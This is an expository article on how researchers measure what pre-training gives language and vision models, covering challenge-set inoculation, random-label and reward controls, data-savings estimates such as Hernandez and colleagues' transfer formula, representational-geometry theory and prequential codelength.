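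Five of their six challenge datasets tested inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word-overlap dataset adds the irrelevant phrase "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, and the negation dataset adds "and false is not true". After training on 100 examples from either dataset, an inference model called ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores, and it still did well on the original test. This is the first outcome. ESIM could already judge the sentences and only had to learn to ignore the extra phrase.

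Two other datasets led to the second outcome. One contained spelling errors, and even a version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did not adapt to them. The other lengthened the first sentence by adding "and true is true" five times. ESIM had initially lost only 2.5 points on that dataset, so it had little to recover.

The dataset on reasoning with numbers led to the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and a second inference model after 750, but both became much worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that so few examples had taught the models arithmetic, so they looked for a shortcut and found that three simple rules could answer 82% of the questions. For example, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the correct answer was "neither" 95% of the time.

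In the sixth dataset, models answered questions about a paragraph that ended with a misleading sentence. After training on 400 examples, the BiDAF model had closed more than 60% of the gap but lost about 7% on the original test. It may simply have learned to ignore the last sentence.

The method is not very informative when nearly every question in a dataset has the same answer, because the model will learn to give that answer. Liu and colleagues also reported results at the learning rate that gave the best challenge score, which implicitly uses extra challenge examples. This makes the successes look somewhat better than they should, but it strengthens the evidence for the second outcome, since the models failed to adapt even at the best learning rate.

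The models in these experiments had already been trained on the standard dataset for the same task, so their rapid recovery shows what that training had taught them. They were not pre-trained language models like BERT, which is the main limitation of these experiments as evidence about what pre-training teaches. The idea needed a separate test on a model with general pre-training.

### Changing the challenge after inoculation

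In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with BERT and tested whether what it learned carried over to different examples. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, where it reached 84.7% accuracy. They then generated two large sets of new questions from sentence templates.

The first set covered two ways of saying the same thing, such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT scored 50.8% because it nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. After training on up to 4,000 examples, its accuracy on contradictions rose from almost 0% to 90%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only about 2%. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this means the original training data had a gap.

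Further tests mostly supported this interpretation. BERT did about as well on verbs that were not in the new training examples as on verbs that were. But it did worse on complex sentences when it had trained only on simple ones than when it had trained on complex ones. It had learned something general about these verbs, but it still needed training to find the parts of a complex sentence.

The second set was about numbers. For instance, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2. BERT began at 39.8% accuracy, did well after about 10,000 examples, and was nearly perfect after 100,000. That also looks like the first outcome, though BERT lost up to 6.5% on MultiNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did much better on new sentences with numbers in that range than on sentences with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. On those other ranges,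 its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. Training and testing used the same sentence templates, so unfamiliar grammar can't explain the failure.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised pairs of numbers. This is plausible because the range from 30 to 49 contains only 400 ordered pairs, which 20,000 examples can cover many times over. They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness, not just a gap in its original data. That conclusion may go too far, since such a narrow range puts little pressure on a model to learn a general rule, and BERT did well when its training numbers ranged more widely. But the experiment does show that a model can recover on a challenge dataset without learning the skill the dataset was meant to test.

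### Connecting a model to what it already knows

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests two explanations for an error BERT makes after training on MultiNLI. BERT tends to predict that "The lawyer saw the actor" implies "The actor saw the lawyer", apparently because the sentences contain the same words. It may never have learned the relevant grammar in pre-training, or it may have learned it but not use it, because MultiNLI contains few examples where word order changes the answer.

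If BERT has already learned the grammar, a few examples of one sentence type should be enough to get it to use word order, and it should improve on other sentence types too. If it hasn't, it should need many examples of each type, with little transfer between them. Checking for transfer makes this a better test than measuring learning speed alone, because the added examples don't include the other sentence types.

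Min and colleagues took sentences from MultiNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these examples to the 297,000 in the training set and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture. This differs from inoculation, in which the challenge examples come after the original training. They then tested BERT on HANS, a separate challenge dataset.

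With 405 added examples, BERT's accuracy on simple swaps rose from 19% to 100%. On all cases where the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, it rose from 28% with no added examples to 73% with 1,215. Accuracy also rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", although none of the added examples targeted that construction. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels did not help, so the examples had to have meaningful grammar. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions stayed at 84%.

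However, BERT also became more inclined to answer "does not follow", even when the second sentence did follow. On cases with shared words where the answer should have been "follows", its accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Averaging the two kinds of case gives a fairer measure of whether it could tell them apart:

| Sentence type | Without added examples | With 1,215 added examples |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with shared words | 62% | 75% |
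| Relative clauses | 66% | 86% |
| Prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager") | 71% | 88% |
| Passives ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 51% | 40% |

So BERT did improve on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, but it ended up worse than guessing on passives. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had some of the grammar it needed but may have lacked usable knowledge of passives. They also tried adding passive sentences to the training set, which helped even less with the passive cases in HANS.

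The transfer to new sentence types is good evidence of prior knowledge, but Min and colleagues used only BERT. They did not include a control used in oLMpics, a network that receives the same examples without pre-training. Such a network might also have learned something fairly general about word order from MultiNLI and the added sentences together.

### Controls on newer models

Researchers still use random-label controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a classifier could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, because a completely random shuffle would not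 have ruled out this explanation. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, classifiers trained on the real labels beat the control by an average of 0.284 when the model was Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen 2.5 7B, their average lead was 0.263.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned random answer letters to questions about pictures as a control. At one position in the input, classifiers did over 25 points better on the real answers than on the random ones. At another, the difference was below 10, and the paper concludes that the model holds no specific information about the answer there. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) left out this kind of control in a study of letter counting, arguing partly that a single linear layer has very little capacity to memorise. That reason alone is not very reassuring, because Hewitt and Liang's linear classifier scored 71.2% on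 random labels.

Inoculation by fine-tuning seems to be much less common now. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa-Large on questions about tables, with 100 to 300 examples. Accuracy improved on the challenge questions but fell on the original ones, which is the third outcome. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) used it mainly to improve a model rather than diagnose it, and noted the risk that models might overfit to quirks of the challenge data. "Inoculation prompting", a term in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is a different technique that uses prompts during training to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits.

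A more recent study, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), put the challenge examples in the prompt. It made small changes to elementary-school problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Adding one or five other altered problems to the prompt helped the leading models of early 2025, but they still scored over 30% lower than on the original problems. Five examples in a prompt are a much weaker treatment than fine-tuning on 100, so this result does not establish the second outcome. Stronger models have also since replaced those in the study.

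### Training without correct answers

Another response to Hewitt and Liang's problem is to train the model without telling it which answers are correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Instead of rewarding correct answers, as is normal, they assigned rewards at random, so the rewards could not teach the model the task.

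One experiment tested copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training. At the end of the main stage of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of newly generated arithmetic problems. Training with correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After a little more pre-training on carefully chosen data, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before training with rewards, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

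Random rewards also produced large gains in earlier experiments, but memorised test questions may have contributed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a well-known mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem on that test, the same model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the OLMo-2 results because Mao and colleagues generated their own problems.

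One of Mao and colleagues' controls resembles the removal of language in oLMpics. They replaced the training questions with random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. The training questions contained no mathematics, so the model can hardly have learned arithmetic from them. It may have learned to use arithmetic it already knew, or just to produce answers more reliably. Mao and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

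The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs. Across twelve versions of the model from the later training stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A failure to improve with random rewards is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill. The best runs should also be interpreted with caution, because choosing them by their test scores brings the correct answers back into the procedure.

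## How many examples does pre-training save, and why?

The controls described so far mostly compare learning curves vertically, measuring how many points pre-training adds at a given number of examples. Researchers can also compare two curves horizontally by choosing a score, finding how many examples each model needs to reach it, and taking the difference or the ratio. This measures how many training examples an advantage such as pre-training saves.

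For instance, Hoiem and colleagues trained image networks to recognise types of places, with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training photographs). Augmentation reduced the error about as much as adding 80% more photographs.

The number of examples saved is often easier to interpret than a gain in points, because five points near the top of a curve can be much harder to gain than five near the bottom. But it can't be calculated at a score that one of the curves never reaches, and it is imprecise where a curve is nearly flat. If a model's accuracy rises by only one point between 2,000 and 4,000 examples, an error of one point in the measured score can change the estimate by a factor of two.

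### From text to Python code

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied this method to pre-training itself. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, and others had already trained on ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they estimated how much Python a model of the same size would need from scratch to reach the same test loss. They then subtracted the Python that the pre-trained model had actually used. They call the difference the effective data transferred, and when fine-tuning data was scarce it followed a simple formula:

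D_T = c × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the results. For pre-training on text, c is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. (The paper writes k for c.)

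For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 19,000 × 9.68 × 774. This comes to about 142 million characters, roughly 475 times the fine-tuning data. The paper reports a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case, read from its plotted curves, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single model.

With ten times as much Python fine-tuning data, D_T rises by a factor of only 10^0.18, or 1.5, to about 216 million characters. Pre-training saves more characters in total, but the ratio of D_T to fine-tuning data falls from 475 to 72. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data.

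The saving also depends on the pre-training data. When half of it was code in other programming languages, c rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, D_T becomes about 546 million characters, nearly four times the amount with text alone.

Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python, and they used training settings chosen for learning from scratch on text. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. The formula gives zero when there is no fine-tuning data, so they use a single character of data to represent the zero-shot case. They then estimate, in what they call a speculative calculation, that pre-training on text helps a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, as much as training on 370 million characters of Python would.

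Effective data (D_T) measures how much pre-training helped, not what the model learned from it. If pre-training had made the model better at learning in general, that would count towards D_T even if it had taught the model nothing specific to code.

### What an instruction is worth

Some of the examples in a training set mainly show the model what the task is. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many examples a written description of the task can replace. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large in two ways. The first added a new output layer, with random starting values, that chose between numbered answers. The second used a prompt to turn the task into a sentence with a blank, which the model filled with a word such as "yes" or "no". Their training sets ranged from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

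To summarise the horizontal gap, they took the area between the curves over the range of scores that both reach and divided it by the height of that range, which gives the average gap in examples. Suppose the prompted model needs 50 examples to reach 60% and 100 to reach 70%, while the other model needs 100 and 300 for the same scores. The gap grows from 50 examples to 200, so the average is 125 if both curves are straight lines between these points.

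Le Scao and Rush also ran a control in which random first names replaced the meaningful answer words. The model might have to fill the blank with one name for "yes" and another for "no", and it could learn which was which only from the training examples. These are the average advantages over the new output layer, in training examples, with the standard deviation for each:

| Task | Normal prompt | Prompt with names as answers |
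|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (inference) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (inference, 250 examples in total) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

On CB, nearly all of the prompt's advantage came from meaningful answer words. On MultiNLI, almost all of the advantage remained when names replaced those words, presumably because the training set was large enough for the model to learn what the names stood for. On WiC, the prompt made performance worse.

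The 3,500 examples saved on MultiNLI show how much a learning curve can depend on the way the researcher asks for the answer, since both versions started from the same pre-trained weights and so had the same prior knowledge. The exact figures are less certain than they look in the table, because Le Scao and Rush plotted the best score achieved with each amount of data or less, not the average, and chose the best prompt for each task. They also set aside between 50 and 500 labelled examples for development, which the training-set sizes don't include.

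*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) made a similar comparison for CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph zero-shot by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's frozen representations, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class as well as the full training sets. They interpolated between these results to estimate how many labelled images the classifier needed to match the zero-shot score.

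The median was 5.4 images per class, but the mean was 20.8 because a fifth of the datasets needed many more, up to 184. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier needed 16 images per class, or 16,000 in total. On one dataset of flowers and another of satellite images, training on a single labelled image per class worked better than using the class names.

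Radford and colleagues suggest that class names work well because they specify the category directly. A photograph of a dog on a beach could be an example of a dog, a beach or a sunny day, and a classifier trained on that photograph alone can't determine which is meant. These numbers therefore measure what the class names add to CLIP's existing knowledge, not how much data its pre-training saved. Using better phrases, and averaging over many of them, also raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 5 points. If the researchers used labelled images to find those phrases, the comparison leaves out some of the data behind the zero-shot score.

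### Recent measurements

Researchers still convert improvements into amounts of data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) does this to compare ways of training a 150-million-parameter model when there are only 4 million tokens of data from the target subject. The researchers run a standard training method with several amounts of target data and fit a curve to the losses. They then find where the curve matches another method's loss, and the amount of data at that point is that method's effective data. They use the curve only between amounts they have tested, to avoid extrapolating.

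In some recent comparisons, the model without pre-training never catches up. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained the language model T5 to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements such as temperatures or prices. Models that started from random weights stopped improving, while the pre-trained ones continued to improve. The saving has no finite value at losses that only the pre-trained models reached. Riachi and colleagues conclude that no amount of extra data would close the gap, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had found that the advantage disappears with enough data.

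That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The plots show performance over training time, so a model that stops improving may need different training settings rather than more data. The study also found that a better language model is not always a better starting point. A version of T5 with extra training in following instructions did worse than a model starting from random weights for the first 6 million tokens of time-series data.

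*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports an even larger gap in speech recognition. The researchers trained several models on 82 hours of speech in a new language, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. The models with random weights finished 60 to 77 points behind, and one of them got stuck repeating itself on 1,145 of the 1,250 test recordings. The researchers had not tuned the learning rate for these runs, but they doubt that better settings would close much of the gap, because 82 hours is far too little to learn speech recognition from scratch. The experiment can't show how many hours of speech pre-training saved, because no model trained from scratch came close to the pre-trained models' scores.

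### When the saving shrinks

With enough training data, a model that starts from random weights can learn from the task what another model learned in pre-training. Pre-training can even make results worse. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models, with about a million parameters, on more than 100 million characters of Python, the models that started from random weights did better than the pre-trained ones. The pre-trained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size could usefully learn from. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if the weights had hardened. They did not test whether better training settings would prevent it, and they note that large models might behave differently.

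Freezing part of a pre-trained model can have a similar effect. *Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation* (2025) compared three ways of training a model to predict chemical properties. With about 100 examples, both pre-trained versions did better than the one trained from scratch. With a large artificial dataset, the version trained from scratch did better than the one with frozen layers, which had fewer weights to adjust.

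The choice of pre-training data also matters less as the task data grows. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues pre-trained image models on several collections of captioned pictures and fine-tuned them on nine tasks. Scores differed noticeably between collections when there were few examples per class, but most of these differences disappeared with the full training sets. Averaged over the tasks, full fine-tuning gave 79.5% accuracy with the worst collection for each task and 82.4% with the best. Training from scratch gave 65.7%, so pre-training still helped a lot even when the choice of collection made little difference.

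For example, in recognising textures, with 120 training images per class, the model pre-trained on the best collection scored 7.5 points higher than the one pre-trained on the worst. In recognising diseases of the cassava plant, with about 17,000 training images in only five classes, the difference was 0.5 points. The tasks also differ in other ways. Entezari and colleagues chose their training settings by test score, so differences of a point or less mean little.

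However, the advantage of pre-training does not always shrink as the amount of labelled data increases. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested ten models pre-trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. They compared each one with a model of the same design trained from scratch. Pre-training improved the average score by only 0.4% with 2% of the labelled data, but by 8.2% with all of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that pre-trained features become useful only after they have been adapted to the task with enough labelled examples. Alternatively, 2% of the data may have been too little for either version to do much better than guessing, in which case comparing their scores at that amount could not show a large advantage.

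More pre-training does not always keep increasing the saving, either. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 4,800 image models' accuracy on their pre-training task with their accuracy on new tasks after 1 or 25 labelled images per class. As accuracy on the pre-training task rose, accuracy on many of the new tasks levelled off well below 100%. That level depended on the pre-training dataset, so the difficulty of the new task can't be the whole explanation. In some experiments, a change that made models worse at the pre-training task made them better at new ones.

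A formula that Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters gives one way to estimate how much further pre-training could help:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

In this formula, p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training would remove. A, α and β are fitted constants, separate from those in the formula for Python. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G stays the same. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, because only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss it contributes.

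For biographies set in a fictional world, G was 2.57. The formula gives a shrinking term of 0.05 at the model's last pre-training step (143,000), so unlimited further pre-training would be equivalent to having only 17% more fine-tuning data. For recent mathematics papers, G was 0.17 and the shrinking term was 0.04, so unlimited further pre-training would be equivalent to having about 40 times as much fine-tuning data. The estimate of 40 is very uncertain, because changing β by one standard error can move it as low as 23 or as high as 84.

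It makes sense that pre-training on real text helps less with invented biographies than with mathematics. But the formula also gave a small gap, 0.55, for the genome of a house cat, which hardly resembles ordinary text. Barnett's explanation is that the genome contains little that the model could learn, so most of its loss falls under E. A small transfer gap therefore doesn't by itself show that pre-training covered the subject.

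### Why good features reduce the data needed

Suppose the right answer to every question is a weighted sum of 1,000 input numbers. If the data contain no errors, a model without pre-training needs 1,000 independent examples to find the weights, just as solving for 1,000 unknowns requires 1,000 equations. Now suppose that pre-training has already combined the inputs into three features, and that the answer is a weighted sum of those three. The model still has to learn the three weights, but three independent examples are enough.

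Pre-trained features rarely fit a new task this well. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) analyzes a linear model in which the old and new tasks have different weights. Fine-tuning corrects the weights along directions in which the training examples vary and leaves them at their pre-trained values in all other directions. The remaining error therefore comes from differences between the two tasks in those other directions.

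The number of examples a model needs depends on which input dimensions two tasks differ along, as well as how much they differ. Shachaf and colleagues simulated inputs with 1,000 dimensions, 50 of which varied much more than the others. When the tasks differed only along those 50 dimensions, the error fell to zero well before 1,000 examples. When they differed by the same amount along only the other 950, the error was lower after very few examples but then fell more slowly.

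*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) develops a similar idea for kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs. Similarity is measured by a fixed function called a kernel, which determines which patterns are easier to learn. If the kernel treats animals of the same size as similar, a few examples are enough to learn which animals are large, but learning which ones have stripes takes many more.

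A kernel splits any task into components and ranks them by strength, and the learner needs fewer examples to learn the stronger ones. Canatar and colleagues call this spectral bias. They measure how well a task suits a kernel by the share of the task that lies in the strongest components. They prove that if one task has a larger share than another, no matter how many of the top components are counted, it will have lower error, relative to its scale, at every training-set size.

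Their results also apply to certain neural networks in the limit of infinite width, but not directly to pre-training, because the kernel stays fixed. An explanation of the savings from pre-training must also include that pre-training changes which inputs the model treats as similar, in a way that suits the new task.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, proposed a more concrete account for learning categories. A network represents a picture as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Pictures of one kind of animal form a cloud of points. To learn two new categories, a simple classifier averages the representations of k examples of each and assigns every new picture to the category with the nearer average. The classifier should need few examples if the clouds are compact and far apart.

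Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the main terms of the formula for the error on category a when the other category is b. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × [s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/k] / √(1/(Dk) + v_b/k + v_a)

- s is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the squared radius of cloud a.
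- R_a and R_b are the radii of the clouds. If b is the larger cloud, the classifier makes fewer mistakes on a.
- D is the effective number of dimensions in which cloud a spreads out.
- v_a and v_b measure how far each cloud stretches along the line between the centres.

The error is the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNR standard deviations above its mean. For example, suppose the clouds have equal radii and no stretch along the line between their centres, with s = 0.4 and D = 25. The formula then simplifies to SNR = √k. One example per category gives an SNR of 1 and an error of 16%, and four give an SNR of 2 and an error of 2.3%. If better pre-training doubled s to 0.8, reaching the 2.3% error would take one example per category instead of four, a saving of three quarters.

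More dimensions also help. A single example differs randomly from the centre of its cloud, and if the cloud spreads over many dimensions, only a little of that difference lies along the direction that separates the categories. But some overlap between categories remains however many examples the classifier averages, because v_a is not divided by k.

The formula closely predicted the errors of a pre-trained image network on new kinds of objects after one, two or five examples. The same classifier performed poorly on a network with random weights. Later, *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applied the theory to the language model Llama 3 8B, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied it to visual puzzles about abstract rules.

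### Learning a missing feature

The account based on clouds of points assumes that the features stay frozen, but fine-tuning can also create new ones. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a case where pre-training has supplied every feature except one. Each input is a list of d random numbers. Each feature takes a weighted sum of those numbers and replaces a negative result with zero. The correct output is the sum of m + 1 features, m of which the pre-trained network already computes exactly. The rest of the network starts with tiny weights that point in a random direction.

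They prove that the network can learn the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to d, however large m is. Learning all the features from scratch would take a number at least proportional to m × d. For instance, with 500 inputs and 20 known features, the missing feature has 500 unknown weights, while the full set of 21 has 10,500. The theorem does not give exact numbers of examples for either case. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre‑Trained Models Scale* similarly proves that, with methods that train only part of a model, better pre-trained models need fewer examples for a new task.

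This network could learn quickly even if it lacked one feature it needed, because it already had the others. Quick learning would therefore not show that it already had that feature. This is an exception to the rule that a model without a skill needs many examples to acquire it.

The result also depends on how the researcher trains the network. Boursier and Flammarion let the output weights adjust much faster than the weights inside the features. The output weight for the missing feature then becomes large, which makes that feature change quickly while the existing ones hardly move. In a simulation with 500 inputs, 20 known features and 4,000 examples, this method did much better on new data than ordinary fine-tuning, which damaged the existing features. A penalty for moving the feature weights away from their pre-trained values also worked well. Training only the output weights worked poorly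 because the network could not learn the missing feature.

The proof leaves out much of what makes real fine-tuning difficult. It assumes that the known features are perfect and unrelated, that the answers contain no errors, and that only one feature is missing. It also requires d to be large compared with m², so that the missing feature is likely to start in a suitable direction, and it treats the output weights as adjusting infinitely fast. Boursier and Flammarion got similar results in simulations that relaxed some of these assumptions, using features that were not exactly unrelated and a network that had actually been pre-trained. But the theory covers only two-layer networks, and a real task may require a language model to learn several features at once or change ones it already has.

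## How is speed of learning expressed in bits?

Researchers can also measure learning speed by codelength, the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who has the questions and the same pre-trained model. A model that learns the task quickly has a short codelength because it soon predicts most of the labels, and predictable labels take few bits to send. Unlike accuracy, codelength distinguishes a lucky guess from a confident correct answer, because it depends on the probability the model gave to each correct label. Researchers can also calculate codelength for models that never reach a given target score.

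### Sending labels with a model

Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their correct labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the questions. If there are two equally likely labels, Alice needs one bit for each, a 0 or a 1. With a model that predicts the labels, she can use fewer bits by giving short codes to likely labels and long codes to unlikely ones. In the best code, a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Fractions of a bit make sense because Alice can encode many labels together.

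Bob needs the same trained model to decode the message, and sending him the weights would be expensive. At 32 bits per weight, even a small network with a million weights takes 32 million bits. The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids this:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a pre-trained model. They agree on how to train it, including the random seed.
2. Both copies compute the probability of each possible label for the first question. Alice sends the correct label, which costs −log₂ of the probability the model gave it.
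3. Alice and Bob both train their copies on that question and its label. The copies stay identical because the training is identical.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next question until Bob has all the labels.

Bob ends up with the labels and a trained model, although Alice never sent any weights. The total cost is:

codelength = −Σ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is question i, yᵢ is its correct label, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probability the model assigns after training on the first i − 1 examples. Each term in the sum is the model's loss on an example it has not trained on yet. Term i is the height of the loss curve at i − 1 training examples, when averaged over many random orderings. The sum of these heights is the area under the curve, so a model whose loss falls early has a short code.

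As an example, suppose models A and B learn a task with 1,000 two-way labels, A quickly and B slowly:

| Labels | Model A, bits per label | Model B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **280 bits** | **520 bits** |

Without a model, the labels would take 1,000 bits. Both models end at 0.2 bits per label, which means they give the correct label a probability of about 87%, so a test at the end of training would not distinguish them. The whole 240-bit difference comes from the 400 labels in the middle, each of which takes 0.6 bits more with B.

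Training again after every label would take too long, so researchers usually send the data in blocks. They send the first block with a code that treats all labels as equally likely, train on that block, use the trained model to send the second, then train on both, and so on. If they start each time from a fresh copy of the pre-trained model, the codelength approximates the area under a learning curve. Donoway and colleagues instead keep updating one model, a batch at a time. Their codelength is the area under the first pass of a training-time curve, which can differ from the area under the learning curve even for the same model and data.

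### Real labels and random labels

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Neural networks seem to fail by this standard, because their weights can take up far more space than the labels the networks predict.

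Blier and Ollivier (2018) showed in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the prequential code removes this difficulty. They used two standard image collections, one of 60,000 handwritten digits and one of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Without a model, the labels take 199 kilobits for the digits and 166 for the photographs. With the best networks, they took 4.1 and 45.3 kilobits. These networks started from random weights, so the experiment measured how fast they learned without pre-training.

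Blier and Ollivier also proved that no method can compress completely random labels by more than a trivial amount. With 1,000 random two-way labels, the chance that a given code saves more than 11 bits is less than one in 1,000. A network can memorise such labels and score 100% on its training examples, but this doesn't help it predict the next label.

*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) used the code to measure how quickly pre-trained language models learn a new task. It compared ordinary BERT with a version that had also been trained on related tasks, including other question-answering datasets. Both models then learned SQuAD, in which the model answers a question by marking a passage in a Wikipedia article. Their final scores were almost the same, at 86.5 out of 100 for ordinary BERT and 87.1 for the other version, but ordinary BERT's codelength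 was 102.4 kilobits and the other version's was 31.7.

That difference arises partly from how Yogatama and colleagues calculated code length. Ordinary BERT began with an untrained output layer, so they encoded the first 10,000 examples as if every label were equally likely. The other version already had a trained output layer and could predict those examples from the start. It scored 62.9 before seeing any SQuAD questions. Its shorter code therefore reflects familiarity with the form of the task as well as any better understanding of language.

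Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied codelength to Hewitt and Liang's experiment with random labels. They froze ELMo and trained a classifier with two hidden layers on about 950,000 words, to predict either real parts of speech or a random label that stayed the same for each word. Here are the results for ELMo's basic word vectors (layer 0) and the two layers above them:

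| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Codelength, real labels | Codelength, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the classifier was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. Layer 0 represents each word without its context, which is enough to look up a memorised label but not to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Codelength still distinguished the two tasks, because the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode.

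The reason is that accuracy comes only from the end of training, when the classifier has already met most of the words in the test. Codelength also includes the cost of getting there. With random labels, each new word is expensive the first time, whereas the patterns behind real parts of speech also apply to new words. (These random labels are still compressible, unlike the ones in Blier and Ollivier's proof, because each word keeps its label. Without a model, they would take about 5,100 kilobits.)

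Hewitt and Liang's results depended on the size of the classifier. Voita and Titov tried ten classifier designs on layer 0. Accuracy was misleading for eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code with all ten. Codelength also varied less than accuracy across random seeds. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 was more accurate depended on the seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

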